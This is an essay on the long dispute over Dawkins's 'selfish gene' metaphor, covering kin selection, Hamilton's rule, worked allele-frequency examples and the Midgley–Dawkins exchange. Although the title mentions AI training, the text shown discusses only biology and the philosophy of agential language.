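# The dispute over calling genes selfish, and what it implies for agential language about AI training

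## Genes, natural selection and the phrase "selfish gene"

In 1976 the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene*, a popular book on evolution in which he described genes as selfish agents that build bodies to get themselves copied. Biologists and philosophers have argued about that description ever since. Some of the argument is about biology, but much of it is about whether attributing aims, interests and strategies to genes is a compact way to report facts about heredity or leads to mistakes about causes and about people. *Agential language* describes a thing in terms of aims, interests, strategies or choices, whether or not it has a mind. Writers on artificial intelligence now use similar language about training procedures and parts of trained networks, so the dispute applies there too.

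### Alleles, frequencies and fitness

A gene is, roughly, a stretch of DNA at a particular place on a chromosome. The DNA at that place can come in different versions, called *alleles*. Most familiar animals carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, so a population of 1,000 animals has 2,000 copies of a given gene. If 600 of those copies are allele G and the other 1,400 are allele g, the *allele frequency* of G is 0.3. If a generation later the population still has 1,000 animals but 640 copies of G, the frequency has risen to 0.32, and the population has evolved in the population geneticist's sense.

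Luck can change a frequency that much. Natural selection is the part of the change caused by what the alleles do, as when animals with G leave more offspring on average because of some effect G has on their bodies or behaviour. An organism's *fitness* is its expected number of offspring, and an allele's fitness is its expected number of copies in the next generation. Because these are expected numbers, a well-equipped animal's fitness is no lower if lightning happens to kill it before it breeds.

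Biologists also speak of "a gene for" some behaviour. *Biological Altruism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when they write of a gene that causes altruism, they mean one that makes its bearer somewhat more likely to behave altruistically. Upbringing and environment can still have a large influence.

### Why altruism was a puzzle

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when its behavior raises the fitness of others and lowers its own, whatever its intentions. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call warns its companions but draws the predator's attention to itself. Worker ants are a more extreme case, since they are sterile and spend their lives raising another ant's young.

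It seems that natural selection should remove such behaviour. A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others call and runs less risk, so it should leave more offspring than the callers, and silence should spread. This leaves the question of how calling became common.

Until the 1960s many ecologists and students of animal behaviour, including Konrad Lorenz, explained much of what animals do as being for the good of the group or the species. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, lists some of the explanations students used to absorb: territories exist to space a species out, old animals die to make room for the young, and predators hunt with restraint so as not to run out of prey.

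An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what is wrong with this. Animals meet in pairs and gain fitness from each meeting. Two altruists get 11 units each, and two selfish animals get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish animal, the altruist gets nothing and the selfish one gets 20. In a population of altruists, everyone gets 11, but a single selfish mutant meets only altruists and gets 20, so its type multiplies. If pairs form at random, the selfish type does better whatever the mix of the two, so it spreads until everyone is selfish and gets 5 instead of the original 11. Dawkins called this "subversion from within".

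But groups full of altruists might outlast groups full of selfish animals, so altruism might survive through competition between groups even while it loses ground inside each one. This is *group selection*, and Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most others. The idea is coherent, but individuals are born and die much faster than groups do, so selfish mutants have many chances to arise and take over before a group's advantage can count. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of mathematical population genetics, tried in 1932 to show that a gene for altruism could at least begin to increase in a population split into small tribes. But the biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963) that the gene's frequency falls from the start, so its absolute number must eventually fall to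 zero as well, unless the tribes keep re-forming in a way that brings the altruists back together.

John Maynard Smith in 1964 and George Williams in 1966 made the general case against group selection. Mathematical models appeared to support them, since group selection had a marked effect in the models only under a narrow range of conditions. These arguments did not rule out group selection, but after them a biologist who said that a trait existed for the good of the species had to explain how it survived when individuals without it could leave more offspring.

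### Williams's gene and Hamilton's rule

Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that if adaptations are not for the good of the species, they must benefit something that lasts. Socrates, for example, does not qualify. He died, and his particular combination of genes was lost with him, because the cell divisions that make eggs and sperm break up every such combination and put the pieces into new ones. Some of the pieces he carried may still exist.

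In *The Selfish Gene Revisited* (2017), Dawkins repeated the definition he had taken from Williams, that a gene is any portion of a chromosome that potentially lasts "for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection". A gene in this sense has no fixed length. Shorter stretches are less likely to break when chromosomes exchange segments, so they last longer and fit the definition better. Dawkins joked that a strictly accurate title for his book would have referred to the "slightly selfish big bit of chromosome" and the "even more selfish little bit".

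Some biologists use the word "gene" differently. To someone who studies how embryos develop, a gene is a resource that cells use to build and maintain the organism. The science writer Philip Ball made this point in a 2026 *Scientific American* piece, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *For Dawkins, a Second Sour Publishing Anniversary* (2026). Science and Culture Today is an intelligent-design outlet and not a neutral party. Some disagreements about what genes "really" do arise partly because people use the word in these two senses.

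Williams argued that selection can act on a single gene even though most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits. However complicated the interactions, replacing one allele with another will have some average effect on fitness across all the bodies in which it occurs. If that effect is positive, the new allele will tend to spread. A successful allele must therefore raise fitness, on average, in combination with the other genes it usually occurs with.

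Hamilton had already used this way of counting to solve the altruism problem, in the same note of 1963, which runs to barely three pages. Imagine an allele G that disposes its bearer to help others and an allele g that does nothing. What decides whether G spreads, he wrote, is not benefit to the animal that helps but "whether it is to the benefit of the gene G". Relatives are more likely than strangers to carry copies of G. Help to a relative can therefore put more copies into the next generation than the helper loses. In its modern form, which Meehan and Shackelford (2021), in *W.D. Hamilton*, set out, Hamilton's rule is

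*rB > C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* their relatedness: the probability that they share an allele at a given place because both inherited it from a common ancestor. For full siblings *r* is one half, for half-siblings one quarter, for first cousins one eighth.

If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more than it otherwise would, *rB* is ½ × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the cost of 1, so the allele behind the behaviour spreads. Counting copies gives the same answer. If the helper carries one copy of G, each of its offspring has an even chance of inheriting it, so giving up one offspring loses half a copy on average. The sibling has an even chance of carrying the same G, and if it does, each of its three extra offspring has an even chance of inheriting it, so the average gain is 3 × ½ ×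 ½ = 0.75 of a copy. If the recipient were a cousin, *rB* would be 0.375 and the allele would decline. If the sibling gained only two offspring, the gain would equal the loss. Hamilton wrote that an animal acting on this principle would give its life only to save more than two brothers.

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) used the term "diluting effect" for the rest of the benefit, which goes to relatives' other genes. This part adds alleles in the proportions already present in the population, so it can slow the change in allele frequency but cannot reverse its direction.

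Biologists now call this process *kin selection*. It does not require an animal to calculate anything, or even to recognise its relatives. A bird that feeds whatever begs in its nest will mostly feed its own young, although cuckoos exploit this behaviour by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. In his 1964 model, Hamilton assumed slow selection and, for most of the derivation, random mating. He warned that the model does not cover brand-new mutations.

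Later work showed that altruism can evolve without kinship. Those who receive help must carry the allele more often than chance would allow, and Hamilton said in the 1970s that relatedness was only one way to bring this about. In the payoff example above, altruists who always met altruists would get 11 against 5 for the selfish, whether or not the altruists were related. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson rejected kin selection on roughly this ground, calling it an unnecessary reformulation of natural selection. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* gives the standard reply, that Hamilton had already identified their supposed alternative. Biologists have also revived group selection in a more careful form called multilevel selection, though this does not justify the old habit of explaining traits by the good of the species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia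 of Philosophy, multilevel selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases.

Hamilton used agential language about genes in the technical literature in 1964, twelve years before Dawkins's book. He wrote that "from a gene's point of view" it is worthwhile to deprive many distant relatives for a small reproductive advantage. He also gave a parallel account centred on the organism, which would appear to be trying to maximise its *inclusive fitness*. This is roughly the organism's own reproduction, excluding the effects of others' help or harm, plus its effects on relatives' reproduction weighted by *r*. The two accounts are mathematically equivalent, so describing the gene as the agent was a choice.

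### What Dawkins argued in 1976

Dawkins had been using the idea for a decade by then. In 1966 the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked Dawkins, then a research assistant with a new doctorate, to give some lectures in his place. Inspired by Hamilton, Dawkins wrote in his notes that genes are "in a sense immortal". Matt Ridley tells the story in a *Nature* article excerpted in Boing Boing's *Richard Dawkins wishes he'd named his "The Selfish Gene" book* (2016).

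Dawkins wrote *The Selfish Gene* for readers with no training in biology, but biologists read it too. Hamilton reviewed it in *Science* and thought almost everyone could read it. According to the publisher's page for the fiftieth-anniversary edition (Dawkins, 2026), the book has sold millions of copies and has appeared in over 30 languages. A great many people have therefore encountered natural selection through this metaphor.

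The thesis, which later writers call the *gene's-eye view*, is that to explain an adaptation, one should ask how an allele's effects change the number of its copies. Bodies matter as what Dawkins called "vehicles" for genes. Alleles persist through many bodies and can become more or less common, whereas an individual organism, as Dawkins later put it, has a frequency of one. Much of the book applies this view to behavior that looks unselfish, such as parental care, help among siblings and cooperation between unrelated animals.

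In the title *The Selfish Gene*, "gene" has Williams's sense of a lasting bit of chromosome, and "selfish" describes effects on survival and copying, not motives. The title leaves out the comparison that makes it true, which is with rival alleles for the same place on the chromosome. The same allele may be thoroughly cooperative toward genes at other places, since it does well only in bodies that they help to build. Dawkins has said for this reason that *The Cooperative Gene* would also have served as a title. Science and Culture Today quotes Ball's retort, which asks what a word can explain if its opposite would do as well. That is a fair question about the title, but it has less force against the theory, because "selfish" and "cooperative" describe an allele's relations to different sets of genes.

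Dawkins used the title *The Selfish Gene* to mean that genes have effects which favour their own copying. A reader who meets only the title could instead take it to mean that genes have motives, or that people are selfish. No party to the dispute believes that genes have motives, and nothing in Hamilton's rule depends on it. The claim that people are selfish is about human psychology and does not follow from the claim about copying. In the sibling example, G spreads *because* its bearer gives something up. A human bearer may do this out of love, while an ant presumably has no motive at all. The arithmetic is the same for both, so we cannot infer a bearer's motives from it.

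### What critics and defenders disagree about

Defenders of the phrase hold that it is harmless as long as the user can translate it into literal terms. Dawkins himself says that anyone who proposes an adaptation must be able, if challenged, to restate the proposal in the rigorous terms of neo-Darwinism. Critics, beginning with the philosopher Mary Midgley in 1979, reply that words like "selfish" carry their everyday meaning however the author defines them. In a 2026 *Nature* article that Science and Culture Today also quotes, the historian of science Nathaniel Comfort is troubled that Dawkins portrays organisms as passive and implies that traits such as aggression are "hard-wired into people". Kin selection theory does not imply this, since a gene "for" a behaviour only changes the probability of that behaviour. But Comfort is objecting to the book and its manner, which can leave readers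 believing that such traits are hard-wired even though the theory does not imply it.

The physiologist Denis Noble raises a different objection, about causation. He holds that organisms use genes to make the molecules they need, and that genes are not active causes. Dawkins answers in *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024), in a passage translated in Znews' *'Gene bất tử'*, that genes must be active causes if evolution by natural selection is to happen at all, and that genes use organisms. He insists that the disagreement is not just about wording. He is right that it raises a substantive question, whether differences in DNA cause changes in populations, and on Hamilton's account they plainly can. But the two men also disagree about whether organisms use genes or genes use organisms, and counting alleles cannot settle that.

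Most of the later dispute is about how much it matters that agential language can be translated into literal terms. A sentence like Hamilton's about the gene's point of view can be translated, and anyone can check the translation against *rB > C*. It is harder to tell whether people who think and write in the agential language make only the claims that the translation allows.

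## How "selfish" is defined and translated into gene frequencies

Defenders of the phrase "selfish gene" make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that biologists define "selfish" technically, in terms of effects, so a gene can literally be selfish. The second is that other expressions, such as what a gene is "trying" to do, are shorthand for statements about gene frequencies. A definition of "selfish" does not cover "trying", so the second claim needs separate support from *translation*, which means restating a sentence about aims in purely causal or statistical terms.

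### The behavioural definition

In *The Selfish Gene*, an entity is altruistic if it behaves in a way that raises another such entity's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour has the opposite effect. "Welfare" means chances of survival, and even a small change in them counts. Dawkins (1981) repeated this definition in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, a reply to Midgley, and insisted that biologists who use it are not speaking metaphorically. He thought the word "selfish" was no more misleading than physicists' use of "charm" to describe some fundamental particles.

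Dawkins gives the example of an oak tree, which presumably has no emotions and cannot calculate. He would still call it altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded neighbouring saplings less, because this would lower its own prospects and raise theirs. Dawkins suggests that natural selection might favour such an oak if the saplings were close relatives, which is Hamilton's condition again. An oak whose smaller canopy helped only unrelated saplings would be just as altruistic by the definition, but its kind would probably die out.

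The words "another such entity" mean that we must compare like with like, an oak with other trees or an allele with other alleles. Calling an allele selfish therefore compares it with rival alleles and leaves open how the animal that carries it treats other animals. Midgley denied that an author can so easily detach an everyday word from the motive it implies, but the definition is at least clear enough to apply.

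### From an aim to a count

"Trying" has no such definition. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins allows himself to ask what a single selfish gene is trying to do, on the condition that we could always "translate our sloppy language back into respectable terms". Midgley quotes this passage with some scorn in *Gene-juggling*, her 1979 attack on the book.

Dawkins's 1981 account of maternal care shows how "selfish" might be translated into gene frequencies. If an allele leads a mother to look after her offspring, the offspring that inherit it tend to live, whereas copies of an allele that leads her to neglect them tend to die with them. Over generations the first kind of allele replaces the second, which explains why maternal care is so common.

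We can turn this into a procedure and try it on the sentence "the gene makes mothers look after its copies". The first step is to name the allele and its alternative, here a care allele and a neglect allele. The second is to name the difference in their effects. Suppose mothers with the care allele spend time and food guarding their young, so they produce only 4, each with a 0.5 chance of surviving to breed. Mothers with the neglect allele produce 5, each with a 0.3 chance.

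Third, count copies. To keep this simple, imagine a population without sex, in which every offspring inherits its mother's allele and every mother breeds once. Of 1,000 mothers, 100 are carers. The expected numbers of surviving young are:

- carers: 100 × 4 × 0.5 = 200
- non-carers: 900 × 5 × 0.3 = 1,350

The care allele's share of the new generation is 200 / 1,550, or about 12.9%, up from 10%. The ratio of carers to non-carers grows by a third every generation, so if nothing else changes, carers will be in the majority by the eighth.

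The last step is to remove the gene's aim from the explanation, which works without supposing that a gene wants anything. Mothers with this allele guard their young, so more of those young survive. The young carry the allele, so it becomes more common.

If guarding the young also exposes the mother to predators, she lowers her own chances of survival and raises theirs, so she is altruistic by Dawkins's definition. Her behaviour also makes the care allele more common relative to the neglect allele, so the care allele is selfish by the same definition. These judgements are consistent because the first compares a mother with her young and the second compares two alleles.

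The example also shows how much depends on what we count. A biologist who measures altruism by offspring would not call this mother altruistic, since she leaves two surviving young on average and a non-carer leaves 1.5. The neglect allele's frequency falls even though its copies increase from 900 to 1,350. The number of copies falls only if something limits the size of the population. If the habitat has room for 1,000 animals, we should expect about 129 carers and 871 non-carers.

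More importantly, counting can show that a plausible agential story is wrong. Suppose guarding raised survival only to 0.35. Carers would then leave 1.4 young each, and their share would fall from 10% to about 9.4%, even though it would still sound sensible to say that the gene makes mothers look after its copies. Or suppose mothers guarded nests at random. Everyone's young would then survive equally well on average, but carers would still produce 4 young to the others' 5, so their share would fall to about 8.2%.

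One could also treat the mother as the agent and say that care raises her inclusive fitness. Dawkins grants that most specialists did this and that the two descriptions are essentially equivalent. He preferred to talk about genes because fitness is hard to calculate and easy to misunderstand.

### What "a gene for X" means

The first step of the procedure assumed that there is an allele for maternal care. According to Dawkins, geneticists who speak of a gene for something are always talking about a difference between individuals, so the assumption does not mean that one stretch of DNA builds a whole pattern of behaviour, though it can sound that way.

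Making and colouring an eye requires a vast number of genes. Calling one of them "a gene for brown eyes" means that, in a normal environment, having this allele instead of its alternative is responsible for the difference between brown-eyed individuals and others. The normal environment includes the other genes that are common in the population. If everyone had two copies of the allele and no other eye colour ever occurred, the stretch of DNA would still exist, but the phrase "a gene for brown eyes" would have no meaning.

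The behaviour can therefore be as complicated as we like. Dawkins's example is reading, a learned skill that nobody supposes a gene could assemble. If an allele reliably caused a brain lesion that prevented its bearers from learning to read, geneticists would by convention call the ordinary allele at the same place a gene for reading. In a tribe that had schools but where almost everyone carried the damaging allele, only the few people with the ordinary one would learn to read, and reading would be inherited according to Mendel's laws. Dawkins says that the case is hypothetical and that he knows of no evidence for such a gene.

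He adds that the label is a matter of convenience. In the Pleistocene, the damaging allele might have been called a gene for being unable to read animal footprints. An allele that caused total blindness would also prevent reading, but people would name it after its more noticeable effects.

Dawkins uses a second analogy to explain how a small genetic difference can have a definite effect without corresponding to any definite part of the body. He suggests that genes are less like a blueprint than like a recipe for a cake. We cannot break the cake into crumbs and match each crumb to a word of the recipe. But if we change one word, bake a hundred cakes from each version, and find that the two batches differ consistently, then that change is responsible for the difference, even though it may have altered every crumb.

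This convention does not imply that genes fix what an animal will do. In a review of Dawkins's sequel, *The Extended Phenotype*, Cosma Shalizi ranks its opening among the most impressive refutations of genetic determinism he has come across. Knowing that there is a gene for reading, in this sense, tells us almost nothing about how anyone comes to read. It also doesn't tell us why the allele is common, because an allele can spread through an effect other than the one it is named after. The claim that the care allele spread *because of* maternal care therefore needs separate evidence.

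### Must behaviour come in single-gene units?

Midgley thought the whole approach required a false view of genetics. She argued that individual genes could compete directly only if all behaviour divided into units of action, each inherited separately and governed by a single gene. But genes and traits do not match one to one, as Williams had already acknowledged. Midgley objected to phrases such as "the grudger gene", Dawkins's name for an imagined gene that makes birds refuse help to those who have refused it to them.

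Much of this quarrel concerned honeybees. In some strains, workers open the wax cells of diseased grubs and throw the grubs out of the hive. Breeding experiments by Walter Rothenbuhler had suggested that one gene controlled opening the cells and another removing the grubs. Dawkins asked readers who could not believe there might be a gene for saving companions from drowning to remember these bees. Midgley replied that this was the only case of its kind and that nobody had proved it. By Dawkins's account, Rothenbuhler had studied two generations. Midgley thought it would take about seventy generations of outbreeding to rule out that each "gene" was really a row of neighbouring genes inherited together. Even that, she added, would not show that these genes affected nothing else.

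The last point is the easiest to answer, because the convention allows a gene for brown eyes to have any number of other effects. As for the row of neighbours, Dawkins replied that neighbouring stretches of DNA that almost always travel together count as one gene, in the sense of "gene" that he took from Williams. The risk of the stretch breaking up only has to be small compared with the risk of selection eliminating it. Suppose that some behaviour depends on two neighbouring stretches that separate about once in a thousand generations. If they spread roughly as fast as the care allele, they will have taken over the population long before their separation makes much difference.

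I think Dawkins is right about this, and his case would hold even if the bees' behaviour depended on twenty genes. Selection requires heritable differences, and a difference can have a simple cause even when the behaviour is complicated. But he overreaches when he says that Midgley has in effect disavowed the evolution of behaviour by natural selection. One of her footnotes cites work on mating behaviour in fruit flies as a properly conducted study of a gene's effects, so she was not denying that genes affect behaviour, though the footnote is hard to reconcile with her remark that the bees are a unique case.

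Midgley's stronger point is that genes work differently in different contexts. Dawkins's convention deals with this by holding the context fixed, but contexts change. If predators disappeared and unguarded young came to survive with a probability of 0.45, non-carers would leave 2.25 young each, and the care allele would decline even though the allele itself had not changed. Dawkins concedes something similar about models that assign one gene to each strategy. His hunch was that their main principles would still hold if realistic genetics were added, but their quantitative predictions would not.

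### Which sentences translate

Some of the most notorious sentences in *The Selfish Gene* are easy to translate into statements about gene frequencies. "Genes are competing directly with their alleles for survival" means that as one version of a gene becomes a larger share of the total, the other versions become a smaller share. Dawkins meant only this, though Midgley thought he could not, because it would leave genes at different places free to cooperate and so ruin his case. In 1981 Dawkins described evolution as differences in how successfully genes are copied relative to their alleles, which is compatible with such cooperation.

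The statement that "at the gene level, altruism must be bad and selfishness good" can also be fully translated into gene frequencies. Dawkins says in the same passage that "good" means long-lived. An allele whose effects increase its rivals' copying and reduce its own will become rarer. This is true, but nearly by definition, and Dawkins remarked in the book that he had defined the gene so that he could not help being right. Midgley concluded that the thesis was empty. That seems too hasty to me, because whether an allele for guarding young will spread depends on numbers such as 0.5 and 0.3, which do not come from any definition.

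Other sentences translate only if we add assumptions. Dawkins's book describes large fish that let smaller fish clean their teeth and then do not eat them, although the cleaners are often the size of their normal prey. The biologist Robert Trivers had explained such behaviour as a favour done in the "expectation" of a later return. Midgley objected that animals do not calculate in this way. Dawkins replied that they need not even remember. If cleaners keep to one place and large fish return to it, a fish that spares its cleaner can have its teeth cleaned again. An allele for sparing cleaners will spread if later cleanings are worth more than one meal. We can therefore remove "expectation" only by assuming that large fish return to the same cleaners and that the benefit is large enough, and observation could show either assumption to be false.

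The hardest case in this group is a sentence about the origin of sex: "A gene 'for' sexuality manipulates all the other genes for its own selfish ends." Midgley said this would be a plain mistake in a student's essay, and that calling it a metaphor could not help because the sentence was supposed to state the metaphor's literal meaning.

I think the claim that a gene for sexual reproduction "manipulates" other genes can be translated into gene frequencies. Compared with its alternative, some allele causes its bearers to reproduce sexually, which changes how all their other genes are passed on, and this change increases the number of copies of the allele. The translation assumes that a single genetic difference separates sexual from non-sexual animals, and that the sexual allele gains copies as a result. The second assumption was far from secure. Midgley quotes John Maynard Smith, who wrote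 in the preface to *The Evolution of Sex* that he had not made up his mind about what maintains sexual reproduction. Dawkins answered that later in the same book Maynard Smith endorses gene-selection models of sex and cites the "manipulates" passage in their support. Midgley and Dawkins can both be right, since someone may endorse a kind of model without knowing whether its assumptions hold. But using the word "manipulates" implies that someone has already confirmed that the allele gains copies.

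Finally, some sentences cannot be translated into statements about allele frequencies. The clearest example is "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." If "selfish" has its everyday meaning, this is a claim about human motives. If it has the behavioural meaning, the claim is that people tend from birth to help themselves at others' expense. That might be true, but it does not follow from genes being selfish, because a selfish allele can spread by making mothers altruistic, as in the parental-care example.

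ProSocial World's *why is everyone still so muddled about selfish genes* argues from the early passages of *The Selfish Gene* that the public did not misread Dawkins, who did present selfish individuals as the main outcome of selfish genes. That is a fair reading of those passages, but not of Dawkins's considered view, at least by 1981, when he wrote that the facts of animal behaviour "deny individual egoism as a rule in nature". It would be better to admit that the sentence about being born selfish is a mistake than to try to translate it into gene frequencies.

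### Is "robot vehicles" literally true?

Dawkins does more than defend "selfish" as shorthand. The preface to *The Selfish Gene* describes us as "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". Midgley had assumed he would call this a metaphor. Dawkins replied that it was literally true, provided certain key words are defined as biologists define them.

"Selfish" has a definition. "Blindly" can mean without foresight, which genes lack. "Vehicle" can mean a body whose features affect how many copies of its genes it leaves, although the word has raised problems of its own.

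The word "molecules" is already a problem, because bodies do not preserve molecules. The DNA molecules in a mother's cells perish when she does. Only the sequence lasts, because it is copied from one molecule to another. Dawkins himself says in the same article that genes survive only as "information copies" of themselves, and he calls the fact that a gene can perpetuate only its likeness a linchpin of his case.

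"Programmed" needs more reinterpretation before it is literally true. Dawkins compares bodies to computers programmed to win at chess, but a chess program has a programmer who intended it to win. Biologists can drop the implied programmer, as Midgley points out they have dropped the inventor once implied by "mechanism". The remaining claim is that genes influence how bodies develop, and that selection has favoured influences that led to more copying. That claim is literally true, but Dawkins elsewhere describes the same relation by comparing genes to a recipe, and few people would use "programmed" for how a recipe affects a cake.

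Dawkins offers no biological definition of the remaining word, "robot". He cannot mean it in the everyday sense of a machine with no purposes except those its makers gave it, because his book ends by assuring readers that "we have the power to turn against our creators". If a robot can do that, calling something a robot rules out very little.

With every word repaired, Dawkins's sentence becomes roughly the claim that organisms develop under the influence of genes and tend to have features that led to the copying of those genes in the past. I accept that claim, and it is surprising in its own way, but it replaces the original sentence and shares hardly any words with it. Almost any sentence is literally true if its author may define the key words afterwards. Dawkins would have done better to argue that his sentence can be translated, because he would then at least be admitting that it needs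 translation.

### What disappears in translation

Writers call genes "selfish" partly for brevity, even if they could always restate the claim in terms of gene frequencies. A full translation has to mention two alleles, a difference in effect, a normal environment and a count, and few readers would get through a book written that way.

Translating *The Selfish Gene* sentence by sentence into gene frequencies would also lose the habit of asking what a gene would "gain" from a puzzling behaviour. We would get a long list of claims about particular alleles, most of them already in Hamilton, Williams or Trivers. Maynard Smith, reviewing the sequel, *The Extended Phenotype*, in the London Review of Books, observes that *The Selfish Gene* contains no new facts and no mathematics, yet made an original contribution to biology. He thought it offered a new world view. Asking what a gene would gain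 leads biologists to look for copies of it in other bodies, which they might never do if they thought only about the animal's own survival. The question is a good way to find hypotheses, but it does not confirm them.

Translation in the other direction is riskier. *The Selfish Gene* also says its metaphors can be turned "back into gene language", and Midgley took this to mean that all talk of whole organisms only describes genes figuratively. If that is what Dawkins meant, he was wrong. The parental-care calculation required watching mothers to count how many young they produce and how many of those survive when guarded.

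## The Midgley–Dawkins exchange: does the everyday meaning come back?

On page 3 of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins claimed that we are born selfish, which does not follow from anything about gene frequencies. The sentence may just have been careless, but Midgley thought that the everyday meaning of "selfish" had come back along with the word, and that the whole book depended on that meaning. She and Dawkins argued about this in the journal *Philosophy*. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie began the exchange in 1978, and it had run to five papers by 1983.

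### Cheats, suckers and grudgers

In *The Law of the Jungle*, Mackie (1978) asked whether natural selection ever favours what is good for a group. He admired Dawkins's book and borrowed an example from it, an imaginary species of bird plagued by dangerous ticks. A bird can peck the ticks off most of its body, but it needs another bird to clean the top of its head. Dawkins supposed that each bird inherits one of three "strategies". Suckers groom any bird that needs it. Cheats accept grooming and never return it. Grudgers groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but refuse any bird that has failed to return the favour.

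As an example with invented numbers, suppose that birds meet in random pairs and that each pair has five rounds in which to groom each other. A bird gains 3 points each time it is groomed and loses 1 each time it grooms, and birds with higher totals leave more offspring. Two grudgers groom each other every time and get 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 each. A grudger that meets a cheat grooms it once, loses 1 and stops, while the cheat gains 3.

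| | Meets a sucker | Meets a grudger | Meets a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucker gets | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Grudger gets | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Cheat gets | 15 | 3 | 0 |

If there are only suckers and cheats, a cheat always averages 5 more than a sucker, so the suckers die out. This is another example of what Dawkins calls "subversion from within."

Grudgers change the result. In a population of grudgers and cheats, let *p* be the frequency of grudgers. A grudger averages 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1, and a cheat averages 3*p*. Grudgers therefore do better, and spread, only when *p* is above one eighth. At 10% they average 0.1 against the cheats' 0.3 and decline. At 20% they average 1.2 against 0.6 and spread until the cheats are gone. The population can thus settle as all cheats or all grudgers, and a few birds of the other kind cannot take over in either case.

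Adding suckers does not change this threshold. With these payoffs, as long as there are any cheats, the grudgers' share grows if it is above one eighth and shrinks if it is below, however the rest of the population is divided. But when there are no cheats, suckers and grudgers behave identically, so the grudgers' share can fall below one eighth by chance without any bird being worse off. If cheats then arrive, they take over.

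Midgley reported the result as a victory over the suckers in which grudgers "might well do best of all". Dawkins replied that she had missed the point, since whichever of the two remaining strategies, cheat or grudger, is common enough will do better because it is common. He was right, and Mackie's argument about groups depended on this point.

Mackie imagined the birds living in isolated regions, each with a different mix of the three strategies. Some regions would become all cheats and others all grudgers. If the ticks were deadly enough, the cheats would die out, and grudgers could recolonise the empty regions. Mackie called this a genuine, though exceptional, case of group selection. Dawkins usually objected that groups blend with their neighbours and change from within, but in Mackie's example the regions are isolated and each outcome is stable.

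Dawkins thought this might be a real contribution to biology. Group selection needs groups that differ a good deal from one another, and in Mackie's story, selection within each group produces those differences. Dawkins left it to mathematical modellers to find out whether the idea would work.

### From birds to people

The quarrel arose because Mackie extended the comparison from birds to people. He remarked that a grudger is "rather like you and me", and he compared suckers to saints, because Socrates and Jesus recommended repaying evil with good. Suckers allow cheats to prosper, and this seemed to him to give fresh support to Nietzsche's view that Christian morality does harm, though he added that there was little danger in practice, since so few people live like saints. He also warned that we cannot simply apply conclusions from biological models to human beings.

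Midgley paid more attention to the Nietzsche remark than to the warning. She objected that most animal altruism is care of the young, who will never repay it. "Altruism is transitive long before it is reciprocal", she wrote, meaning that animals pass help on before they trade it. She added that real animals don't groom just anyone, because grooming is part of their bonds with friends and relations. She also argued that a man who followed the grudgers' principle would usually treat his employer as his best friend and his children as enemies.

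Her best evidence came from Jane Goodall's observations of chimpanzees. A chimpanzee attacked by a superior may follow the attacker, screaming and holding out a hand, until the attacker touches or embraces it. The two can then carry on as before. Midgley knew of no evidence that any other species bears grudges for long.

Dawkins answered that nobody had disputed the importance of parental care, and that models are supposed to be simplified. Physicists imagine a train passing an observer at nearly the speed of light, he argued, and only a pedant would object that trains cannot go that fast. He said he would have listened if Midgley had called his model a bad one, but that she seemed not to have noticed it was a model.

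This is a good defence of using the birds to show that two stable outcomes are possible. It does not support "rather like you and me", which is a claim about people and needs evidence about them. Goodall's chimpanzees also give a reason to think the model is a poor guide to social animals. Suppose that one of two grudgers misses its first turn by accident, and the other never grooms it again. The bird that missed its turn later repays the grooming it received, gets none in return, and stops too. Each ends up with 2 instead of 10. Animals that could make up after a lapse would keep most of what these two lose. Midgley had complained that a community of grudgers would be terribly insecure.

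Four years later, in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley made a better argument about models. She now said that abstract models were entirely appropriate in theoretical biology such as Maynard Smith's. But Dawkins had opened his book by asking whether life has a meaning and what we are for, and she argued that an author who makes such broad claims cannot leave such large gaps in the argument.

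By then Midgley had mostly dropped her case against Mackie. His reply, *Genes and Egoism* (1981), had appeared in the same issue as Dawkins's, and he died that December. She granted that he had drawn only modest conclusions and had avoided the excesses of psychological egoism (the claim that all human motives are ultimately self-interested), but she did not concede as much about *The Selfish Gene*.

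### Disclaimers and pruned metaphors

Late in the book Dawkins reminds readers not to think of genes as conscious, purposeful agents. Midgley compared such disclaimers to the prayers of Mafia agents. An author who denies that genes have motives, but then draws a conclusion that requires them to have motives, is still relying on the everyday meaning of "selfish".

Midgley argued that Dawkins should have said which implications of his metaphor were safe and which were not. In her view, every metaphor suggests a model, and a model is a metaphor that somebody has carefully pruned. Whoever proposes the model must identify the unsafe implications, and after that nobody may use them, even for decoration. With selfish genes, everyone agrees that conscious motive must be dropped, but the model can keep an allele's effect on its own copying, compared with its rivals'.

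The ban on decoration is stricter than it needs to be. A biologist who writes that the care allele "wants" more copies, and then counts the copies correctly, has made no mistake. But Midgley's idea does suggest checking a text by crossing out everything that requires a gene to have a motive and seeing which conclusions still have support. The explanation of maternal care still holds after this check, but nothing supports the claim that "we are born selfish."

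Midgley expected the whole book to collapse in this way. In 1979 she wrote that Dawkins's central point was that "the emotional nature of man is exclusively self-interested", and that he personified genes because he could not find enough selfishness in animals. That is badly wrong, since Hamilton's rule does not depend on any premise about emotions. A later defence, *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, cites Andrew Brown, usually a sympathetic reader of Midgley, who thought she was about as wrong as anyone could be about the theory.

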